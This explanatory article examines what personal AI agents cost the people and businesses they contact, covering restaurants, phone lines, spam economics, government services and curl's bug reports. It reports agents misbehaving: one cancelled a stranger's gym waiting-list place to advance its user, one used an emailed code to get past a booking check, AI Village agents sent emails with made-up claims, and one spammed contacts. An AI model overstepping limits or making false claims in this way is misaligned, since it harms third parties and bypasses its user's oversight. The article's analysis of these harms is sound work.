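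The published messages are detailed, including the time of one reply and the removed customer's identifier, but they come from Andrew's side of the conversation. The software company told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published advice based on the case the next day. It classed the removal as specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. The request "Move me up the list" doesn't mention other people's places because a person would assume they were off limits. The agent would have had to infer that limit. The gym's software might have enforced it but didn't.

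That same evening, Andrew asked the agent to tell the software company about the flaw, and it drafted an email in his name and waited for his approval before sending it. The agent was therefore able to stop and ask, but it did not do so before making a cancellation that took away somebody else's place.

Agents routinely get past smaller barriers. Anita Kirkovska, who was testing Instinct, was worried to find that it had taken a sign-up code from her email to finish a booking on Resy, a restaurant reservation site. She may well have wanted the table, but the code was meant for the owner of the inbox to type in, and this step had been one of the last points at which a person would notice that a booking was under way.

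### Messages sent for a loosely set goal

In the AI Village, an experiment run by the non-profit Sage, the agents don't work for any particular person. Several language models each get a computer and an email account, and they pursue a shared goal for days or weeks while anyone can watch. In late 2025 the goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game, and no one told the agents whom to write to.

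According to the project's own account, four Claude models wrote roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists within about two weeks. Most of the messages contained factual errors or made-up claims, including exaggerated evidence that others were already using what the agents had built. The project left open whether some of these count as lies. Most of the emails never arrived because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

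The goal in the Village had changed to random acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day an agent there emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Sage then told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

These cases are the easiest to verify, since the project publishes its agents' activity and reported the errors itself. They are also the least like ordinary use, because reducing poverty has no end point, unlike booking a table for four. An agent with an email account and an endless goal can always write to one more person, and each message looks like progress. Something similar could happen if a user tells an agent to "find customers for my business" and leaves it running.

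Agents can send unwanted messages even when their goal isn't vague. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), software engineer Chris Boyd says that after he gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Until then he had used it to email himself a daily news digest.

### What a confirmation step costs

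In most of these cases, a working confirmation step would have prevented the harm. Agents don't ask before every action because users delegate errands to avoid thinking about them.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off concrete. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a month, two of them wrong, and that reading and answering a request for approval takes 20 seconds. Approving everything takes 33 minutes a month, or about 17 minutes for each wrong action prevented. This is a good bargain if the mistake is a $200 fee and a poor one if it is a harmless email. If the user notices only half of the wrong actions, the price doubles. In general, asking is worthwhile when

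chance that the action is wrong × chance that the user notices × loss if it goes ahead > cost of the interruption

The second factor probably falls as the number of requests rises, because someone who has approved fifty correct actions in a row is unlikely to read the fifty-first carefully. This is a reason to ask only when a mistake would be expensive or permanent. If ten of the hundred actions can't be undone, asking about those alone takes just over three minutes a month. The user can reverse mistakes in the other ninety later.

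The sum also leaves out losses that the user doesn't feel. Andrew gained a place from the cancellation, and the stranger bore the loss. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A user who sets permissions for their own convenience will therefore ask for too few checks on actions that affect other people. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends human approval particularly where an agent deals with outside services or other users.

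Providers can also have software check an action without interrupting anyone. Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder and a co-author of τ-bench, has described such a system. According to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), one safeguard screens what comes in from outside, and a separate gatekeeper checks what the agent is about to do, partly to catch the model's own false beliefs. The interview appeared after the flight, booking and email incidents. It is unclear from the interview whether the gatekeeper was already running then, or how many wrong actions it stops.

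### When should an agent ask?

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the user's attention as a scarce resource that several agents share. In its running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which the manager has not mentioned but which may be in the records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing fact or do a unit of work that does not depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. If a search finds the fact before the manager answers, the agent withdraws its question. Each period of delay costs w, each search c and each answer η, and each question also has a fee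 for the interruption. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Suppose they do with probability p, and that each search then finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, and after two to 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

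An agent that has asked its question and has no other work left should keep searching, while the manager is away, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The left side is the chance of success times what a success saves, which is the manager's effort in answering plus an average wait of 1/a periods. If an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is there half the time, the agent should give up after five failures. It should make its first request at once if the fee for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, and after six if it is 60.

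An agent that still has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one that has nothing left. It can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, which raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

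With several agents, which question a manager should answer first can depend on all the others. Suppose purchase A is urgent and a search has a 75% chance of settling it, while purchase B is less urgent and a search has only a 10% chance of settling it. If these are the only two, the manager should answer A first. If we add purchase C, which only the manager can settle, the manager should answer B first and leave A to the search, which will probably settle it and leave the manager free for C. A score calculated for each purchase without considering the others cannot produce both orders.

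Finding the best plan quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It estimates the cost of any plan by adding the cost of each task alone to the extra cost that each pair of tasks causes by sharing one person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most important open task, and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

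They also had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchases of this kind, four at a time, with a script in the manager's place.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

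*Average total cost over ten sets of four purchases; lower is better.*

When the manager was always available, simply asking the manager worked as well as the pairwise policy, or nearly as well. The policy helped more when the manager was rarely available, but costs varied widely between sets, and there were only ten sets. The model chose the right supplier all 640 times. It also recognised every failed search, which the researchers attribute to the design of the documents.

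The agents in this study know what information they lack and never act on a guess, but in the flight and gym cases the agent went ahead as if nothing were missing. Wang and colleagues name guessing as the first thing to add to their model, with the option of redoing the work if the guess is wrong. That would suit a purchase the manager can return, but not the gym's waiting list, where nothing could be redone.

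Still, the model applies directly to permission. Unless the user has already given a standing permission, approval for a particular purchase is a missing fact that no search can find. In the model, a single agent then does best to ask straight away, without searching, and get on with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If several agents are waiting for approval and have nothing else to do, the user should answer the most urgent request first. With a user who is available half the time, the second request then waits two extra periods on average.

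## What do these agents cost the people and businesses they contact?

An agent can do exactly what its user wants and still make work for the people it contacts. In autumn 2026, restaurant owners in New York and London complained publicly about calls from machines, bookings that nobody used, tables that were taken within seconds and long emails written by chatbots. Most of the evidence is the owners' testimony. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) notes that nobody has published comprehensive figures on the disruption in British hospitality.

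### Working out who is calling

Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its phone every day from 11am. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a call he took from what sounded like a very realistic human, though something seemed slightly off. Strauss asked whether the caller was a bot, and it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." He argued with it and told it never to call him again, but admitted that this was not very satisfying because it did not argue back.

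The call took a little of Strauss's time and irritated him somewhat. His order probably had little effect, since it could bind at most the provider whose agent had called, and he did not know which provider that was.

Nobody has confirmed whose agent it was. Muse's own calling feature reaches only American businesses, as do Google's calls from Search and Maps. The caller may have been a smaller company's agent or one using an add-on phone service. Readers could easily connect the restaurants' difficulties with Muse because the Guardian reported on them on 28 November, four days after Meta launched Muse in Britain. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, noted on 16 November that Muse was not yet officially live in the UK.

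An agent that introduces itself at once can still confuse the person who answers. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) describes a recruiter who texted interview details to applicants one morning. That afternoon, a caller that said it was one applicant's AI assistant asked whether the interview could be moved. The recruiter was flustered and at first didn't understand, but said a change was possible, and the agent said it would tell the applicant.

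This call was a success by a benchmark's standards, but the recruiter spent time afterwards looking up what kind of service had called, and thought less of the applicant for not making the effort to ring in person. The call therefore had a downside for the applicant as well as the recruiter, and the applicant may never learn of it, because a transcript would show only a polite conversation about dates. Others who commented on the story disagreed with the recruiter, and some suggested seeing the applicant as good at using AI.

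Companies' security software has the same difficulty as the people who answer the phone. Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out Instinct in early October when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that someone had broken in, so it removed the listings, reset his password, locked the account and advised him to consider running antivirus software, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026). eBay's suspicion was reasonable, because an account taken over by a fraudster's program would look much the same. If many customers use agents, a company has to either investigate more false alarms or relax its checks and miss some real break-ins.

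### Staff time on the phone

Several people who commented on the recruiter's story had taken such calls themselves. One had told the agent that the applicant must call personally because the matter involved personal data. The agent asked whether it could check something else without personal data, then kept returning to the same questions. Another, who got such calls from time to time, said the agent's replies often had little to do with the answer it had just heard. Voice agents made similar mistakes in the benchmarks, but those used simulated callers, so the mistakes didn't waste anyone's time.

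Even a call that goes well saves time only for the user. Koebler quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who had Muse ring a customer service line. It got through the phone menu, waited on hold, spoke to a human representative and resolved the problem. Shwartz Ziv's account isn't neutral, because Meta makes Muse, but it shows that the agent did the user's whole share of the call, including the wait, while the representative had to do as much as for any other caller.

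A long wait also used to put off people with minor questions, and an agent doesn't get tired of waiting. Loosemore, who advises organisations on their online services, expects that agents could "vastly increase demand" on phone lines too, though he thinks those running services probably have a few years to prepare. (The next section covers why the volume grows.)

### Why businesses hang up

TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls*, citing Reuters, reports that some businesses hang up on Muse when they realise they are talking to an AI. No published figure shows how often this happens. The closest evidence is Meta's internal comparison, in which human callers failed in at most 5% of calls and the AI failed much more often.

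If the AI and the human callers made similar calls, closed shops and full restaurants can have caused only a few per cent of calls to fail, because they would have stopped the human callers too. The AI's other failures must then have happened either because it handled the conversation badly or because the recipient refused to deal with an AI. The published figures don't separate these two causes, which affect the business very differently. Hanging up takes a few seconds, while a muddled call can take several minutes and still result in a wrong booking.

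Teng Ren, the chief executive of AI Rudder, blames the agents' timing. He describes a call to a restaurant in a company press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw* (2026). In his example, the host murmurs "mm-hmm" to agree, and the agent stops mid-sentence as if she had asked a question. When she begins, "Tuesday at… let me check," it interrupts to accept Tuesday before she has named a time. She realises she is talking to a machine and hangs up. AI Rudder sells a calling service that it says handles such moments better, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. The τ-Voice results support part of it, since the agents tested often interrupted callers or reacted to murmurs.

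If bad timing is the main reason businesses hang up, they will probably do so less often as voice models improve. But some staff may object to any machine. The caller at Bouchon Racine sounded very realistic, and Strauss still told it never to ring again. For recipients like him, a smoother voice mainly means spending more time on the call before realising that the caller is a machine.

Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, advises shop owners in Chicago to stay on the line because Google's Gemini may be calling to book an appointment. Rosenberg is a consultant who sells AI receptionists, so this too is a vendor's view. A real customer may indeed be behind the call, but staff can't know that in the first few seconds. Machines also ring businesses to sell things, and Bouchon Racine already gets many emails offering to have AI take over its bookings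 and phone calls. A host who has learned to hang up on automated sales calls will also hang up on some customers' agents.

Calls made by humans can also be unpleasant to receive, although using human callers would stop businesses from hanging up on a machine. During Meta's test of human callers, an employee asked Muse to negotiate a bill with an internet and cable provider, and a contractor handled the request. The transcript showed that the contractor made a racist reference during the call. Meta apologised to the employee and said the contractor would not work on its projects again, but TechSpot mentions no apology to the cable company's staff.

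### Wrong, cancelled and unused bookings

Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, makes the strongest complaint about bookings. She told Grub Street, New York magazine's restaurant site, that bookings made by AI are the most likely to be cancelled and the "most prone to errors". *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026), which retells the Grub Street report, gives the example of a table for five booked for a party of two. The restaurant then has three empty seats it could have sold, or staff have to rearrange the room during service. A cancellation does less harm if it comes early enough for someone else to take the table.

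Unlike most commentators, Signorelli can compare bookings. But she gives no numbers, and it isn't clear how the restaurant tells which bookings an AI made. Staff may notice an agent mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose agents make 100 bookings, ten of them with errors, and staff recognise all ten faulty bookings as AI but only ten of the 90 correct ones. They will think that half of AI bookings contain errors, when the true rate is 10%.

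The comparison of cancellations may also mislead because people may use agents for different kinds of bookings. Suppose guests cancel 30% of tables booked a month ahead and 10% of those booked in the same week, whoever makes the booking. If agents make 80% of their bookings a month ahead, and people who book for themselves make only 30% that early, the restaurant will lose 26% of AI bookings and 16% of the others. Signorelli would then be right that AI bookings fall through more often, although an agent's booking would be as reliable as a person's made equally far ahead.

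A booking platform could find out which is true by recording whether a person or an agent made each booking, then comparing errors, cancellations and no-shows among bookings with the same party size, day and notice. OpenTable, one of the largest platforms, is a commercial partner of Meta for Muse's British launch, so it may already be able to identify the bookings that come through that partnership. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

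The only detailed loss figures come from the years before personal agents, when resellers used bots to book restaurant tables and sell the reservations. WTOP's *Why is that hot restaurant so hard to get into?* (2025) reports that resellers took large numbers of peak-time reservations from sites such as OpenTable and Resy and charged diners up to hundreds of dollars each. When a reseller found no buyer, the table could stay empty.

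Cote, a Korean steakhouse in New York, served about 400 customers on a busy night and lost as many as 100 reservations to cancellations and no-shows that it blamed on bots. Zhou, a manager there, put the lost revenue on bad nights at $10,000 or more, Gizmodo reported. That is 100 reservations multiplied by $100, the low end of what one customer spends, so the estimate includes only one diner per reservation. Most tables seat at least two, which would raise the loss, but Cote could presumably reduce it by filling some of the tables with other guests.

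The restaurant also hired two more people to check the bookings every day and replace suspicious ones with real customers. Their wages are a cost on top of any empty tables. Zhou's staff may also have cancelled some genuine bookings by mistake, in which case those guests lost their tables because of the bots.

In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, an executive at a booking platform said that resellers affected less than 2% of its restaurants. Frey, who owns a resale site, denied that it caused any no-shows, saying it warned users who had listed more than ten reservations and sold less than half of them. A reseller could still leave half of their reservations unsold without getting a warning, so Frey's claim holds only if resellers cancelled the unsold ones in time.

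Cote's losses can't predict what personal agents will do, because a reseller books tables without meaning to eat at any of them, while most users of a personal agent want dinner. But since booking takes only one typed sentence, a user might have an agent book three restaurants for Friday and then choose one on the day. Kimberley Coke, who books tables for celebrities, warned that restaurants don't know who is coming when someone books through an app, and that empty tables hurt them most in December. Coke makes all bookings by phone or WhatsApp and has an interest in keeping such personal contacts valuable.

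### Tables that disappear in seconds

A bot can also harm someone by booking a table that its user goes on to use. If 200 people want a restaurant's 40 tables, an agent that books faster than people do changes only who gets one. The restaurant is as full as it would have been anyway, but another diner misses out and will never know which agent was ahead in the queue.

Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, just as OpenTable released the restaurant's reservations. Every attempt produced an error, and a whole month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds. The week before, customers had a similar experience trying to book a one-night pizza event at another restaurant, A16. One had a table for two at the checkout and lost it within two seconds. Barmann doubted that only humans had been trying to book.

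That suspicion may be right, but speed alone doesn't prove it. If enough people are waiting when reservations open, they can quickly book a whole month without any software, as they do with concert tickets. Only the platform can see whether the requests came from people.

Resy's response is therefore better evidence. Restaurants on Resy complained that they were being swarmed by agents that could refresh a page thousands of times and take every available table, and Resy banned bots. According to Faisal, sources at Resy said they had banned several accounts for using bots to book at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a New York restaurant. The sources did not say how many accounts belonged to resellers and how many to people who wanted to eat there.

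When bots take reservations, restaurants can lose customers even when they are full. Rob Mosher, co-owner of Monteverde in Chicago, told the National Restaurant Association (2025), "Guests go online and see no availability and assume they're shut out." Those guests may not try again on a quieter night.

Some restaurant owners want to go back to taking bookings by phone. Jeremy King, whose London restaurants include Simpson's in the Strand, said that diners will find it much easier to get a prime table there if they ring. Strauss would drop online booking if he could, and Cote moved some of its reservations to the phone. Phone booking worked against bots that could only use websites, but an agent that can speak will ring, as one did at Bouchon Racine. It also takes more staff time, because someone has to answer every call, and it disadvantages customers who find phoning difficult.

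### Complaints written by chatbots

When Golden Steer and other New York restaurants try to charge a cancellation fee, the customer may send a several-page email, written as if by a lawyer, questioning whether the fee is legal and demanding the money back. An anonymous executive at a restaurant group told Grub Street that such complaints all sound the same. Customers say they want to "file a formal complaint" and write seven paragraphs about a wait for a table. Then they ask for an explanation, a plan to prevent it from happening again and details of the compensation on offer.

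Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, has noticed another kind of message, meant to win the staff's sympathy. For example, a customer needs to change a table for six "because someone is dying". Staff can't check such a story, and it would be cruel to disbelieve a guest who is telling the truth. If enough of these emails are invented, people with a real emergency will find it harder to get help.

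In most of these cases a person asked a chatbot for a text and then sent it, so no agent acted alone, but the recipient has the same work to do. A seven-paragraph complaint used to take an evening to write, which told a manager that the customer was seriously upset. Now it takes the customer a minute, but someone at the restaurant still has to read it and decide whether the complaint has merit. Some restaurants have begun to use AI too. In the headline of its report on New York, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) describes the result as an argument about a meal that neither side has tasted.

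Travel companies get similar letters. Michelle Couch-Friedman, who helps travellers in disputes with airlines, hotels and cruise lines, describes complaints that read like aggressive legal briefs and sometimes cite laws that don't exist (*Using AI to write complaint letters?*, 2026). They nearly always end with an inflated demand, an accusation of fraud and a deadline.

A passenger named Amanda L. bought a $25,000 ring on a cruise ship and regretted it as soon as she got home. She gave Anthropic's Claude the appraisal, a photo and her recollection of what the sales staff had said. According to Couch-Friedman, Claude told her that she had overpaid and been defrauded, and advised her to dispute the charge with her credit card company immediately. She repeated this to the company by phone, with the ring on the table in front of her, and that night it put the charge on hold while it investigated.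 Claude's advice, based only on her side of the story, thus created work for the card company and put the jeweller's payment in doubt.

Couch-Friedman writes that companies often ignore AI-written letters and may even blacklist the customer. But people come to her when something has gone wrong, and a traveller whose letter got a quick refund would have no reason to contact her. Although her cases show how these letters fail, we can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

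Some of the complaints are surely justified. The man who had to pay $200 for a table that he says Instinct booked without permission might reasonably have used a chatbot to contest the fee. Chatbots also help customers who write badly, or in a second language, to produce a letter that a company's lawyers might take seriously, which they couldn't do before. But managers can no longer tell a sound complaint from an empty one by its style, so they have to check the facts each time. Pictures are no longer reliable proof either, because some customers in Britain now support fake complaints with AI-generated images to get refunds and free meals (Clark, 2026, *AI Food Fraud*).

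### Orders from shops that never signed up

Amazon's Buy for Me lets shoppers choose a product from another company's website without leaving Amazon's app, then places the order on that website for them. In early 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had included their products without their agreement.

A shop gains a sale from such an order, but the customer has chosen from a listing that the shop didn't write and may not know about. If the listing shows a sold-out product or describes a product wrongly, the shop has to cancel the order or take the product back, and the customer may well blame the shop. A large retailer has a department for this, but in a two-person business, one person has to stop packing parcels to deal with it.

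Muse can reach shops in a similar way. Meta has agreements with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet that let Muse use their websites and apps through dedicated connectors. If a company has no connector, Muse uses its ordinary website, so the company can receive an agent's order without having made an agreement, unless it finds a way to keep agents out. eBay and other retailers have banned outside shopping agents, and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge on the same trend.

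Agents also return purchases. Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, told CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that she used to skip returns to Poshmark and Etsy because they were too annoying. An agent called Fo now handles them, and she got $250 back. Many sellers on these sites are individuals or small businesses. If Roszak was entitled to the refunds, the sellers had been keeping money only because claiming it was tedious, and they have no right to complain about losing it. But they have more returned parcels to handle, and a seller who set prices expecting few returns may have to raise them.

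### What recipients gain

Fo also booked Roszak an appointment with her electricity company, which she said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. The company may have saved time too if Fo booked online, but if Fo phoned, the company's staff had as much work as before.

An agent can be a much greater help to someone who has difficulty speaking or hearing on the phone, or who dreads making calls. Loosemore asks whether a call from Muse could count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires organisations to make so that disabled people can use their services. He also worries that people without such a need will use the argument to get their agents through. A business that hangs up on every AI caller will turn away some customers who had no other easy way to reach it, and its staff won't know which ones.

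Agents could also make calls less disruptive by waiting for quieter times. People tend to think of booking dinner at lunchtime or in the evening, when the restaurant's host is busiest, but an agent could wait and call at three in the afternoon. Google already avoids calling late at night and early in the morning. No provider seems to have published figures on when its agents call, so this benefit is unconfirmed. Calls after closing time help a business only if it has a way to answer them, such as the AI receptionists that Rosenberg sells.

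Above all, an agent may bring in a customer who would not otherwise have come. That customer's value depends on whether the business has room. A neighbourhood restaurant with ten empty tables on a Tuesday gains the revenue from a dinner after a two-minute call, even a clumsy one. Bouchon Racine and 4 Charles Prime Rib can fill their tables without help, so an extra request only adds to their work. The loudest complaints come from sought-after restaurants like these, which have the least to gain from agents. Owners of half-empty restaurants may see the calls differently, but the reports include hardly any of them.

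## Why does the volume grow, and when does it become like spam?

Someone who needs a repair will usually ring two or three firms and then stop, because another call means finding a number and waiting on hold again, and it may not produce a better price. This has always protected businesses, since most of the calls people could make to them weren't worth the caller's time. An agent removes that protection because the user types the same sentence whether the agent rings three firms or twenty, while each firm still needs a person to pick up the phone.

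### Three quotes or twenty

The numbers in this example are invented. A user who wants one repair would call 3 firms personally, but an agent calls 20. If each call takes 4 minutes, the firms' staff spend 80 minutes on the phone instead of 12. Only one firm gets the job, so the time spent by the other firms rises from 8 minutes to 76.

It can be sensible for the user to have the agent make that many calls. Suppose that quotes are spread evenly between $200 and $400. The lowest of n quotes is then on average

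200 + 200 / (n + 1)

The third call lowers the expected price by $16.67, the fourth by $10 and the twentieth by 48 cents. Someone who values the time and trouble of a call at $12 should therefore stop after three, but if an agent's calls cost the user 45 cents each, it is worth making twenty.

The user's calculation leaves out the cost to the firms. If staff time costs $30 an hour, each call costs the firm that answers it $2. A user who also had to pay that $2 per call would stop after eight calls.

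| | User's cost of calling | Firms' staff time | Expected lowest quote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls by hand | $36 | $6 | $250 | $292 |
| 8 calls by agent | $4 | $16 | $222 | $242 |
| 20 calls by agent | $9 | $40 | $210 | $259 |

*Invented figures, rounded to the dollar.*

The net benefit to everyone combined is still higher with twenty calls by agent than with three by hand, mainly because the user no longer spends an afternoon on the phone. But it is lower than with eight, because the last twelve calls gain the user about $7 and cost the firms $24.

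The total counts a lower quote as a real saving. That is correct if the cheapest firm charges less because it has a van in the next street. But if the firm has only accepted a smaller profit, the lower price moves money from the firm to the customer, and the total should exclude the quotes. The three totals then become $42, $20 and $49, so twenty calls by agent are worse than three by hand.

Users may have even less reason to limit their calls than in the example. A Muse subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so an extra call costs nothing until the reported limit of 20 a day, which is just enough for this repair. But a firm that knows it is one of twenty has less reason to work out a careful quote and may not give one at all, which would make the extra calls less valuable to the user too.

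### One busy phone line

Extra calls also slow down everybody else's. Take a business where one employee answers the phone, calls last 4 minutes on average and callers ring at random times. The employee can handle 15 calls an hour. The standard formula for such a line, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, gives the mean wait before the employee answers:

mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of calls that arrive per hour and μ is the number the employee could handle per hour. With 9 calls an hour, the mean wait is 9 / (15 × 6) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. With 50% more calls, or 13.5 an hour, the mean wait is six times as long, at 13.5 / (15 × 1.5) = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes.

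Callers wait longer when an employee is busier because random calls come in bunches. An employee who is busy 60% of the time soon works through a bunch, but one who is busy 90% of the time is often still working through it when the next arrives. At 15 calls an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

The additional 4.5 calls take only 18 minutes of the employee's hour. But the nine callers who would have rung anyway each wait half an hour longer, a total of four and a half hours. If agents make the additional calls, their users don't notice the wait, while people who phone for themselves have to stay on the line.

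The formula assumes that nobody hangs up. Some people do, so the queue at a real business would be shorter. However, an agent can hold for as long as its provider lets it, so the callers who give up will mostly be human. A second employee would cut the mean wait to about one minute, even at 13.5 calls an hour, but the business would then be paying two people who each spend less than half their time on the phone.

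### How close this comes to spam

Email spam is the best-studied case of messages that are almost free to send but impose costs on the people who receive them. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people around $100 for every dollar it earned. The true ratio was probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States while the revenue estimate covers the whole world.

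According to a passage quoted in the New Statesman, the costs of spam include the time people spend sorting through junk, the real messages they miss in the junk folder, filtering services, and more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need. Reiley and Rao's working paper of the same title (2012) puts the ratio for spam at three times that for car theft.

The ratio for the repair calls is far lower. The 17 additional calls cost the firms $34 and lower the user's expected price by about $40, a ratio of less than one to one. Even for the twentieth call alone, which costs a firm $2 and saves the user 48 cents, the ratio is only about four to one.

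But as calls get cheaper for the user, the last call costs a firm more relative to what it saves the user. If a call cost the user one cent, it would pay to ring 140 firms. The last call would save the user about a cent and cost the firm $2, a ratio of 200 to one. So an agent's calls become like spam when another call costs the user almost nothing and neither the user nor the provider limits them.

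The comparison fails in one important respect, because most agent calls carry a real request. The user does want the repair and will pay somebody for it, whereas almost nobody who receives a spam email wants what it offers. This makes the average agent call much less wasteful than a spam email, but it also makes the calls harder to defend against. A mail filter can delete spam unread and lose very little. A repair firm that drops every call from an agent loses jobs. (Criminal robocalls, which the next section covers, are closer to spam.)

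### Public services

A court or a benefits office often has a legal duty to process whatever it receives, so it can't stop responding the way a restaurant can stop answering its phone. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines what happens when AI makes it easy to send such offices requests. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. It defines agents broadly, to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

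They expect flooding because people submit a request when they think it will be worth the effort, which is also why the user in the repair example makes more calls. To deal with the state, people have to find out what the rules are and whether they qualify, fill in forms, meet deadlines, and put up with repeated, often dispiriting contact. AI can reduce all of these burdens. Demand has risen before when contact became easier. In Boston, an app for requesting city services led to 33% more reports.

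AI can also increase what a person gets from a request. It can find every document that supports a claim or argue the case more persuasively. Someone who would once have received part of an entitlement may then receive all of it, which makes applying more attractive to others.

Middlemen have an even stronger incentive. Claims management companies take a cut of what their clients win, and long before chatbots existed they were using templates to file claims in bulk, for example over flight delays and injuries. They can file more claims than an individual because they can keep looking for new clients as long as the average claim earns more than it costs to file. Some companies already advertise that they use AI for this work. In the Netherlands, where objections to official home valuations surged, a change in the law stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain kinds of request.

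To find out whether flooding is already happening, Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search for surges in demand in 12 countries, and checked the results by hand. They began with 2,288 services and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the change. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of them.

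The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025. The courts attribute most of the rise to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after what it described as a wave of AI-written requests. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefit with AI-forged medical certificates. The Brazilian case is fraud, but in most of the 84 cases ordinary people were acting in good faith.

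Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half of the cases showed both changes. The phone example illustrates only the increase in number. An office that receives the same number of complaints as last year can still fall behind if each is three times as long.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the cases don't prove AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose, so they may blame AI for a rise that also has other causes. They may also fail to notice when an agent has filled in a short online form, because it looks like anyone else's. In nearly all the cases, people had a chatbot write a text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents working through government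 websites on their own.

So far the strain has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues expect the worst strain where a successful request is worth a lot of money and the difficulty of applying has deterred people, as with court claims and tax returns. Some of those people had valid claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past, so if agents helped everyone eligible to apply, the department would run over budget even if every claim were valid. In the German courts, by contrast, people now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

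### The bug reports sent to curl

The curl project is one of the few recipients that have published counts of messages from before and after AI made them easy to produce. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone may report a security flaw in it, and a handful of maintainers must check every report. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about how many reports arrive.

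Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) counted 477 reports up to October 2024, about six a month. Of these, 73 were real vulnerabilities, for which the project paid an average reward of $1,220. Language models then let people write plausible reports without understanding the code. According to one of Stenberg's slides, asking a model for a security problem costs almost nothing.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
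|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April and May 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15% to 16% in April |

At first the reports got worse. In its first six years of paying for reports, the project marked only 11 out of 520 as "AI slop", according to a post by Stenberg under his user name, bagder. By July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were slop, as he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Others looked like careless human work, though he often suspected AI there too. In one December week, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne, the platform that handles them, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 20 December 2025 that none had been confirmed.

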